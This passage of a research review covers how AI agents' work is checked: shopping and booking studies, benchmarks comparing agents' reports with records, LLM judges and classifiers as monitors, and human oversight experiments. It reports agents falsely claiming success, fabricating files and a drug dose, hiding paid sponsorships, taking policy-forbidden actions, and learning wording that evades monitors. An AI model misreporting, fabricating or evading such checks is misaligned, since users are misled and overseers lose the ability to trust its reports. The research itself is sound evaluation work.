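These biases may depend on how much computation an agent uses. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and compared them with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and a listing's position affected their final choices mainly when the models were set to low reasoning effort. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes another experiment by the same researchers, in which eight models were less likely to pick the lowest unit price when the instructions were vague and looking at product details carried an artificial cost. A company that pays for every step its agent takes has a similar reason to keep searches short, and its customers usually can't see how much effort went into theirs.

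Researchers can also plant an option that no informed buyer would want. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models made 6,156 shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of them, though Claude Opus never did.

### When the agent's operator earns a commission

None of the agents in those markets had a reason to prefer one seller. Genasci Smith and colleagues worried about a travel agent whose operator does have such a reason, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested a similar case. They gave 23 language models the role of a flight-booking assistant. Hidden instructions named certain airlines as sponsors and suggested, but did not strictly require, that the assistant favour them. When the customer asked for a recommendation, the assistant could offer a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as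 much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. Models recommended it to customers who seemed well off 64% of the time and to those who seemed poor 49% of the time.

When a customer instead asked for a particular flight with another airline, every model sometimes brought up the sponsored one. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, and most of the newer models stated the price. But on average the models did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models least inclined to recommend sponsored flights, almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned one. A customer who checked the facts in such a message would find no errors.

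The travel blog View from the Wing objects in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* that the models were only following instructions, and that the study treats the cheapest flight as the best one. Some travellers would pay extra for a better airline. The blog is right that the experiment does not show that any real booking service steers its customers.

Two of the follow-up tests weaken the rest of the objection, however. When the instructions told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to serve only the customer, both generally recommended sponsored flights more often than before, in many cases more than 90% of the time, which is hard to explain as obedience. In the other test, the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, so a preference for a better airline was no reason to recommend the expensive one. The models still recommended it 21% of the time on average,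 though the highest rates came mostly from weaker models.

In the mock shop, by contrast, a "Sponsored" label slightly reduced sales, lowering a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. These agents saw a label from the shop, whereas the flight assistants learned of the sponsors from their own operator. An agent that resists advertising from sellers may therefore still favour its operator's partners, so the two tendencies need separate tests.

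Sellers can also influence an agent in less visible ways. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite the description of one product without inventing any features. In a quarter of the cases, this significantly raised the product's share of sales, by as much as 24 percentage points. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) shows that descriptions written by the providers of software tools affect which tool an agent picks. Such descriptions could determine which booking site the traveller's agent searches.

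It is harder to show that such steering leaves people worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, in which 2,012 people chose e-books and the researchers picked the sponsored titles at random. Many more people chose those titles when a chatbot actively promoted them than when search results displayed them prominently. Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers found no significant evidence that people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot valued their books less. The books may have been about equally good, or the people who were steered may never have learned of the book they would have liked more. The $1 offer cannot distinguish between these explanations, because participants compared their book with a dollar and not with the other books.

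A user can sometimes undo the steering by asking to see the options. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the sponsorship experiments on twelve models and found that a user request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the preference for sponsored products in every model. The request did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products, such as predatory loans. It also helps only if the user reads the comparison before the purchase, which people who delegate a whole booking are partly trying to avoid.

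### Several agents on one task

The seller of the folding bike could learn that $38 was a poor price only because Anthropic had run the market more than once. A traveller could similarly send several agents to look for a room and compare what they find. If one returns the €139 room and another the €112 one, she knows that the first missed something. The searches should start at the same moment, as the parallel stock orders with human brokers did.

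If each agent has a 60% chance of missing the best room and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all k agents miss it is 0.6^k. Now suppose that half of all best rooms are on sites that none of the agents search, and that each agent independently misses 20% of the others. Each agent still has a 60% chance of missing the best room, but the chance that all k agents miss it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2^k.

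| Number of agents | All miss the best room, independent mistakes | All miss it, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 52% |
| 3 | 22% | 50.4% |
| 5 | 8% | 50.0% |

In the second case, adding more agents soon stops helping, and the traveller cannot tell from their results which case she is in. If five agents return the same room, it may be the best one, or they may all have missed a better one for the same reason.

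Studies of other tasks suggest that language models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. On each question, repeated runs of the same model varied independently around that model's average error, so averaging the runs removes the random variation but not the average error. Switching to other models helped little because their average errors were strongly correlated.

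The evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies helps much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to make the same mistakes if they came from the same developer or if they were each more accurate. But in the study of numerical estimates, models of the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

Shopping agents also often choose the same products. *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that when one agent chose a product, at least one other agent chose it too 73% of the time, in a study by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. More specific requests changed some of the choices. In a survey by the AI newsletter Latent Space, all the leading models had the same top choice in 28 of 161 product categories. Some of this agreement may be because the products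 are good.

How the user combines the results matters too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote gave the right answer 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A law student without the answer key could not tell which model to believe, but the traveller can check a room's price and location once she knows it exists. She should collect every room the agents find rather than take the one most agents chose, because only one agent needs to find the €112 room.

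The extra searches cost money, and somebody has to compare the results. If the agents make independent mistakes, a second agent raises the chance of finding the best room by 24 percentage points. If that room saves €27, the second search is worth about €6.50 on average, and a fifth is worth €1.40. If the agents have the shared blind spot, the second search is worth about €2.20 and the third 43 cents. Agents can also run in parallel only until they take an action that commits the user. Five agents can look for a room, but if all five have permission to book, the traveller may end up paying for five rooms. Similarly, five versions of an email are useful only if four remain drafts.

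This method works worst when the bias comes from the operator. If a booking company tells its agent to favour certain hotels, all five runs of that agent will have the same instruction. Agents from companies with different commercial partners are more likely to disagree, and the position biases in the mock shop differed enough between models that a comparison might reveal them. But if every agent gets its hotel data from the same supplier, any hotel that supplier doesn't list will be missing from all their results.

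## Tests that compare an agent's report with the facts

An agent that reports a booking it never made is easier to catch than one that missed a better room, because the hotel's records show whether the booking exists. Researchers make this kind of check thousands of times with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. They control the mock company or apps the agent works with, so they can compare what it changed there with what it told the user.

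### From a closing message to a database entry

In tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight or return a purchase. The agent talks with this customer and can read and change the records of a fictional company. Each task includes a specification of how the records should look at the end, and a program scores the run 1 if the final records match it and 0 if they don't. An agent that promises a refund scores 0 if no refund appears in the records.

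A failed run gets the same score whether the agent admits failure or claims success. Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examined 9,876 published runs by eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program searched the closing message of every failed run for claims of completion, such as "successfully", and for admissions, such as "I cannot". It labelled the run a false success if the message contained only claims, an honest failure if it contained only admissions, and ambiguous otherwise. A human reader checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

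| | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 | 9,876 |
| Failed runs | 393 | 895 | 442 | 1,730 |
| False successes, as a share of failures | 45% | 47% | 3% | 36% |
| Honest failures, as a share of failures | 38% | 28% | 79% | 44% |
| False successes, as a share of all runs | 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 6% |

The 616 false successes make up 36% of the failures but only about 6% of all runs. A customer who has just received a confirmation would instead want to know what share of confirmations are false. If every successful run ended with a confirmation, that share is about 12% in airline and retail.

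These figures include some partial successes. An agent that returned three of a customer's four items but reported the whole return as complete gets the same label as one that returned nothing and made the same report. Both customers are misinformed, but the first has only one item left to return.

Models differed widely in how often they claimed success after failing. GPT-5.2 did so in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%, although the Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers. When it falsely claimed success, it tended to use that reasoning to explain why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

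The low rate in telecom suggests that letting customers check the result may reduce false claims of success. The simulated telecom customer can immediately reply that the phone still doesn't work, whereas in airline and retail only the agent can change the records. But telecom is a single domain with only 15 false successes, and its tasks, such as fixing a device, differ from refunds and bookings in many other ways. For example, agents may hand over more telecom tasks to human staff, which counts as an honest failure whether or not the customer can check. A better test would run the same airline tasks with and without giving the customer access to the booking record.

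Advani also used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps for email, calendars, payments, music and shopping. Some of its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. In 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent wrote "success". The two agent designs in this analysis reported success 2,014 times in all, so about 71% of their success reports were false.

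That rate is far worse than in customer service, but the models were much older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. The analysis also left out agents that stopped without reporting anything, and two designs that never report failure. The overall rate is less useful than the pattern within AppWorld, where false reports were most common on the easiest tasks. On those tasks, agents often declared success after only a few steps. False reports were also more common in Spotify (95% of failures) than in Amazon (65%), where a task usually requires a visible change such as placing an order.

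### Why other language models miss false successes

A live service has records but no specification of what they should contain after each conversation. Many developers therefore use an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads what an agent did and decides whether it succeeded. Advani tested five judges on a sample of the customer-service runs and scored them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

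The best result, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's closing message. With the message, it scored 0.58. Judges did not improve much when they were given a checklist, told to go through the conversation step by step, or shown the task's specification with the list of actions the agent should have taken.

The judges relied heavily on confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them scored runs with confident closing messages 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs with admissions of failure. Inferring success from confidence is often reasonable, since successful agents also write confidently, but it is useless for finding false successes, which by definition end with the same kind of message.

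Much simpler programs did better. They counted words and pairs of adjacent words in the closing message, and learned from labelled examples which of them tend to accompany false success. On tasks not in those examples, one such classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83, about the same as a neural network with 184 million parameters. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. In 1,000 conversations with 70 false successes, reviewers would read 100, find about 50 and miss about 20.

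The paper compares this 72% with 13% for the best judge, but that comparison exaggerates the difference. The judge's figures imply that nearly half the runs in its sample were false successes. Flagging 10% of the runs in such a sample can catch only about a fifth of the false successes, even if every flag is right. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, so it is fairer to compare the AUROCs, 0.83 against 0.64.

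The judges' results on AppWorld, where none scored above 0.54, are even less informative. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and every run in that test was a failure, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" each time and scored 0.5. The classifier's 0.95 on AppWorld measures how well it separates false from honest reports of failed tasks, but the agent's own database entry already shows which reports are false.

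The classifier did well on models it had not seen, with an average AUROC of 0.91, but less well on new domains. When it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, hardly better than the best judge. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest version recovered to about 0.8. Someone therefore has to establish the truth in at least 100 cases before the classifier is worth using in a new domain such as hotel bookings.

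Even then, it only recognizes how agents tend to write when they are wrong. If developers trained an agent to avoid being flagged, the agent could learn new phrases, much as the shopping agents trained by Li and colleagues found wording that a fixed monitor missed. Most of the judges were weaker than the agents they judged, so newer judges may do better. A judge that could query the company's records would do better still, because it could check for the refund.

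### Tasks that no agent could complete

Researchers can also know whether an agent's report is true if they make success impossible. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 simple tasks, such as answering a question from a file, and broke something each task depended on, much as the economists used a loose memory module. An honest agent would report the problem. The table shows how often the agents failed to report it.

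| What was wrong | What the agent did | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | Answered without reporting it | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | Answered without reporting it | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was in the folder | Used the other file without saying so | 54% | 3–90% |
| There was no tool for downloading a file | Did not report the failed download | 72% | 30–98% |
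| | Made up the file's contents and saved them | 22% | 5–43% |
| The file to download didn't exist | Did not report the failed download | 61% | 0–83% |
| | Made up the file's contents and saved them | 45% | 0–70% |

One agent searched for a patient's dose of the drug Xarelto and gave a specific dose after its log showed "Dose found: None". Other agents made up whole documents, including medical records, saved them under the requested file names and analysed them as if they were real. A user who checked the folder would find the files there.

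GPT-5 never hid that a file didn't exist. It often wrote a substitute but labelled it as synthetic, which the researchers counted as honest. However, it failed to report a missing download tool in 73% of cases, so a model that reports one kind of failure may not report another.

GPT-5 also served as the judge in this study. That is less of a concern because it mainly had to check whether the answer mentioned the problem, not work out whether the task had succeeded. The term "deceivers" is stronger than the test can support, because the researchers count an agent as deceiving if its report looks more successful than its record, whatever the reason for the difference.

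The wording of the tasks explains part of the result. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no room to report a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement, unreported failures fell from 88% to 48% for one DeepSeek model, from 95% to 73% for Kimi-K2 and from 88% to 53% for GLM-4.5. In a separate test, they told the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual. The rates then fell from between 64% and 83% to 25%, 50% and 30%.

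These results seem to conflict with those of Sethi and Kenzhebayev, whose models never made up an answer when a tool reported an error. The tools here also returned error messages, but the tasks often had several steps, and an agent could try another source after the first failed or move on to the next part of the job. Removing the follow-up task made all three retested models more likely to report a failed download, though GLM-4.5 only slightly. An agent that has to book a hotel, add it to a calendar and email a colleague has similar opportunities to leave a failed step out of its report.

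### Reaching the right result by improper steps

An agent can also leave the database exactly as it should be after telling the customer something false or breaking a rule. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this *corrupt success*. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. GPT-5 then judged every conversation on six points:

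- whether the agent's actions followed the company's policy
- whether its statements about that policy were true
- whether it had done what it said it had done
- whether it reported prices, dates and other data correctly
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

A successful run with a violation on any point counted as corrupt.

| | Retail: right end state | Retail: right end state, no violation | Airline: right end state | Airline: right end state, no violation |
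|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. In retail, Mistral beat Kimi on results alone but fell behind when violations were counted against them. The models also committed different kinds of violations. Mistral often got refund sums wrong or invented flight details, while GPT-5 was the only model that took forbidden actions more often than it misstated the rules.

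This judge did much better than those in Advani's test. The researchers read all 131 airline runs that it had marked as corrupt, and confirmed 94% to 95% of them. The judge had the policy and the correct outcome, and looked for specific contradictions between the agent's words and its record. Rereading flagged runs shows how many flags were false alarms, but counting the violations the judge missed would also require reading the runs it passed.

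The six points vary in seriousness. An agent that books the right flight but misstates the cancellation rules may cost the customer money later, while leaving a question unanswered may cost nothing. Cao and colleagues count either failure as disqualifying, but suggest weighting violations by risk in future.

These tests also measure something slightly different from whether the user would accept the agent's methods. The rules in tau-bench belong to the airline or shop, so an agent that grants a refund against company policy has broken a rule, though the customer may be delighted. Similarly, a check against a hotel's policy would catch a false claim to a corporate discount, but would miss an agent that searched the traveller's private messages with the hotel's approval.

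### Documents that lose content as the agent edits them

A program can compare the fields of a database, but an edited document usually has no single correct version, and writing one for every task would take an expert many hours. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) instead ask a model to make each edit and then reverse it, so that the result can be compared with the original document.

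The benchmark DELEGATE-52 covers 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation. In one task, the model splits a non-profit organization's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges them back into one file in date order. If it does both steps perfectly, the result matches the original document, so any real difference is damage. A separate program for each field ignores harmless changes, such as 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g, and penalizes errors, such as 800 g.

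The researchers put 19 models through ten such round trips, or 20 edits, per document. A score of 100 means the document came back intact.

| | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Documents with at least one serious error after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

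The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, though the loss varied between documents. Serious errors, meaning single round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points, caused about 80% of the damage. With Claude Opus 4.6, half the documents went through all 20 edits without a serious error. A user who checked the first few edits would often find them perfect and might reasonably stop checking before a serious error occurred.

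Weaker models mostly damaged documents by deleting content, which a user may notice because the document gets shorter. Stronger models mostly altered the content instead, and a wrong amount in a set of accounts is harder to spot than a missing page.

Early scores also predict later ones poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 73% after ten round trips, but would have kept 55% if it had preserved 94.2% of what remained on each one. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but finished at 48.3 and 64.1.

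Four of the models scored an average of 6 points lower when given tools to read and write files and run code. The researchers used a basic set-up, and a well-designed commercial product might do better. Document length had a larger effect. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 on those of about 10,000. Python code was the only field in which most models kept documents practically intact, so a programmer's good experience is a poor guide to how well the models will handle an accountant's documents.

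All these figures will soon be out of date. OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The test also measures only whether content survives. If the model files a train ticket under "office supplies" when it splits the accounts, the mistake disappears when it merges them again, and the document gets a full score. A treasurer who asked only for the split would get the wrong total for travel.

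Laban and colleagues also tried general-purpose similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge. None explained more than 25% of the variation in the field-specific scores. A language model judging the finished work is a weak substitute for a program written to compare specific details, both in documents and in customer service.

### Summaries and the texts behind them

Testers can check a summary against the text it summarizes. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a large test of this kind on news. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the test with the BBC and other members in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put 30 questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then compared 2,709 answers with the sources the assistants cited and with their own knowledge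 of the events.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, though not all of these problems were factual errors. The most common problem, in 31% of answers, was sourcing, such as a link that did not support the claim or no link at all. Significant inaccuracies affected 20% of answers, and 14% lacked context a non-expert would need. Gemini accounts for much of the total, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

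The journalists worked for the organizations whose reporting the assistants were using, so they had a stake in the result and may have marked strictly. The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Differences in language or in how strictly the journalists marked could explain some of this range.

The study repeated an earlier one by the BBC. Among the answers the BBC assessed, the share with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the first round had used paid versions of some of the assistants. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 a trade-press report, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still gave the October 2025 figures, which describe products that are now well over a year old.

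A summary can mislead even when its numbers are correct. In one of the answers, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Both figures were in the source, but researchers had been able to study only 29 of the events in detail, including those 25. A reader would think that climate change had worsened 11% of the events, whereas the source reported that it had worsened 86% of those studied.

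Summaries of scientific studies often leave out a study's limits and so make a broader claim than the study did. For example, a trial might find that a drug reduced headaches in 60 women under 40 over six weeks, while the summary says only that the drug reduces headaches. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Even when asked for accuracy, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though the newest in the study date from early 2025.

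### Why an omission is harder to score than a false statement

An evaluator can find false statements in a summary by checking each statement against the source. A contract summary with ten statements requires ten checks, and two evaluators will usually agree on the results.

An evaluator looking for omissions has no sentence in the report to start from. If a summary mentions ten of a contract's 200 provisions, most of the other 190 should be left out, but the evaluator has to read the whole contract to decide which of them the reader needed. A clause that renews the contract automatically every January matters much more to a company that wants to leave in the spring than to one that plans to stay for ten years.

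The omission in the weather example is easier to catch because it changed the meaning of a statement in the answer. The evaluator could look up "25 of 219" in the source and find that the comparison was wrong. Overgeneralized claims about a drug can be traced in the same way. When a summary leaves out the renewal clause, every sentence in it may still be accurate and clear, and checking each one against the contract won't reveal the omission.

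Evaluators can score omissions more easily if they list the essential facts before seeing the summary, then check which ones appear in it. The accuracy of the score then depends on the list. A general list for rental contracts would probably include the rent and the notice period, but not a rule against pianos that matters to a particular tenant.

Emails and meetings raise the same difficulty. A recording of a meeting can show that the minutes are wrong about whether someone agreed to a deadline, but not which of forty remarks an absent colleague needed to know about. An agent that goes through a full inbox and reports "nothing urgent" has made a claim about every message in it, which the user could check only by reading them all.

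### The customer in the script and the real one

For each of these tests, someone has to decide in advance what counts as correct. In tau2-bench, the task writer specifies the final records. If the Lyon booking were such a task, the specification might contain only what the traveller asked for, and the €139 room would pass. An agent would then score no higher for finding the quieter or cheaper room that the traveller would have preferred.

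The same method can also give a failing score to an agent that did well. Cao and colleagues found tau-bench tasks that mistakenly ruled out a legitimate way of helping the customer. An agent that took this route scored 0 because it changed the database in a way the specification did not allow. In other cases the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that approved an action, so the agent never carried it out, and some runs counted as successes by accident.

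Researchers could correct such mistakes by writing better specifications, and could add preferences to them, as in the simulated restaurant market. But a real traveller may change her mind when she learns that a refundable room costs €5 more. The right booking would then change too, so an evaluator would have to ask her what she now wants in order to score the conversation.

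## Experiments on whether people find an agent's errors

Unlike the evaluators in those tests, a traveller checking her own booking usually has only the agent's report and, if she opens it, a *trace*, the step-by-step account of what the agent did. The trace is useful to her mainly for noticing mistakes, but she normally sees it only after the agent has finished, because most current agents leave the user to inspect the final result, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025). Several research teams have therefore given people an agent's finished work, some of it wrong, and counted how many errors they found.

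### Ten wrong totals for an aquarium visit

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser. The screen shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can edit the plan or take over the browser, and the agent asks for approval before any step it cannot undo. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

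In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, a setup meant to encourage them to switch between tasks while the agent worked. One task was to find out how much a family of two adults and children aged five and two would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

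The total also depended on choices nobody had discussed. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. The researchers did not count such default choices as errors unless a participant had asked for something else.

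Another task, adding a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart, succeeded in eight of nine attempts. In the ninth, the participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant read and believed the log, which listed three items as added, but the browser cart held only two.

One participant knowingly left an error uncorrected. The agent had to list a website's tuna appetizers, and the participant saw that it had found five of the six but decided that was "probably good enough". This participant knew what was missing and could decide whether it mattered, unlike the participant whose cart was an item short.

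### A flowchart, a cited summary and a checklist

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. *HANSEL* reports that 96 runs by web agents averaged about 12 steps, of which only three were needed to verify the answer.

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. Another was a short text with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The third was a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would not bring guests to a museum. All three were based on the agent's account, so the checklist showed a tick beside a requirement even if the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it.

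Twelve people, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct.

| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Checklist and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the answer was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the answer was right | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on a wrong answer | 7 min 7 s | 4 min 54 s | 9 min 2 s |

The gap between 39% and 65% is six judgments out of 23. Each display was also used with different tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier. People spent the most time on the checklist and went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays, which could also explain why they found more errors.

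The participants' comments support the idea that the flowchart was part of the problem. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable or logical. A flowchart shows which steps an agent took, but often the agent made its mistake in carrying out one of them. For the aquarium, the boxes "find the youth price" and "calculate the total" would look the same whether the agent had found the price or guessed it.

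A diagram can help people find a mistake that changes the sequence of steps. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a chat record with a workflow diagram and found that the diagram gave clearer support in two tasks where the error showed in the workflow's structure. In another task, the agent accepted a fictional place on a CV as a real European location, an error that the order of the steps would not reveal.

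### Faster checking with the same errors missed

The third study tested a display that combined the checklist and assumptions with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the highlighted text and screenshots that supported it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, from an agent running on GPT-5. They used the new display for four answers and the original trace for the other four, had about five minutes per answer, and could search the web.

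| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when recognizing a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The middle figures can be calculated from the published averages. Participants recognized the same number of wrong answers with both displays. Their accuracy rose slightly because they accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the original trace.

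Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. It was −0.65 for the time taken to recognize a wrong answer, 0.18 for accuracy and 0.85 for confidence in wrong answers that people accepted. These estimates are very uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% interval for time is −1.54 to 0.12, which includes no effect. The interval for accuracy is −0.52 to 0.94, which includes both a decline and a large improvement, and the interval for confidence is 0.01 to 1.88.

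A study with a different design found much the same pattern, which makes the finding more credible. *HANSEL* shows users the web pages that an agent relied on, with its filters and search terms still in place. Fourteen people used it for some tasks and an ordinary display for others, and were asked to submit the correct answer whether or not the agent had found it. They took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer with *HANSEL* and 168 seconds without it. They were also more confident with it, rating their confidence at 6.05 out of 7 compared with 4.82. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the correct answer in 68% of trials with *HANSEL* and 61% without it, a difference of two trials out of 28. Some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had taken them correctly.

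Better displays therefore seem to save time, but they may also make people more confident in wrong answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that their green ticks contributed to this overconfidence.

Neither display could show what the agent had not looked at. One participant in the Magentic-UI study said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. The displays would also not reveal the traveller's €112 room, because the agent never looked at it.

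### Silent defects in code that passes its checks

Computer programs are useful for studying oversight because researchers can plant an error and know which test would expose it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the check but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

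One program was supposed to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. Testing a charge of 50 followed by a refund of 50 would, because the program would return 50 instead of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high for the unrepaired programs as for the repaired ones.

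The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on the choice of defects. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Average confidence was above 4 in both tasks.

Few people simply accepted the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each case.

| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
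| Checked something beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. They most often missed a defect because they checked something but not the right thing. In 23 cases, they did only a general check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, the evidence was on the screen, but they did not realize what it meant.

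Asking an agent to check its own work adds less than a user might expect, because agents already do so. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents tried to verify their work in 99.5% of cases, yet many errors remained. Even when verification revealed a faulty solution, they fixed it only about half the time.

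### What did go with finding a defect

The time participants spent on a task indicated whether they had fixed the silent defect better than their confidence did. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of this difference arises because repairing a defect takes time.

Participants rated their checking as more thorough for defects they fixed (4.14 out of 5 on average) than for the rest (3.49). Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed another, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than those who gave low ones. People also gave the ratings after the task, so finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough.

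Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants wore smart glasses and a watch, but neither their eye movements nor their heart rate reliably distinguished success from failure.

Participants seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a task with a visible failure, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11 (9%). Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Overall, participants were about as successful before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

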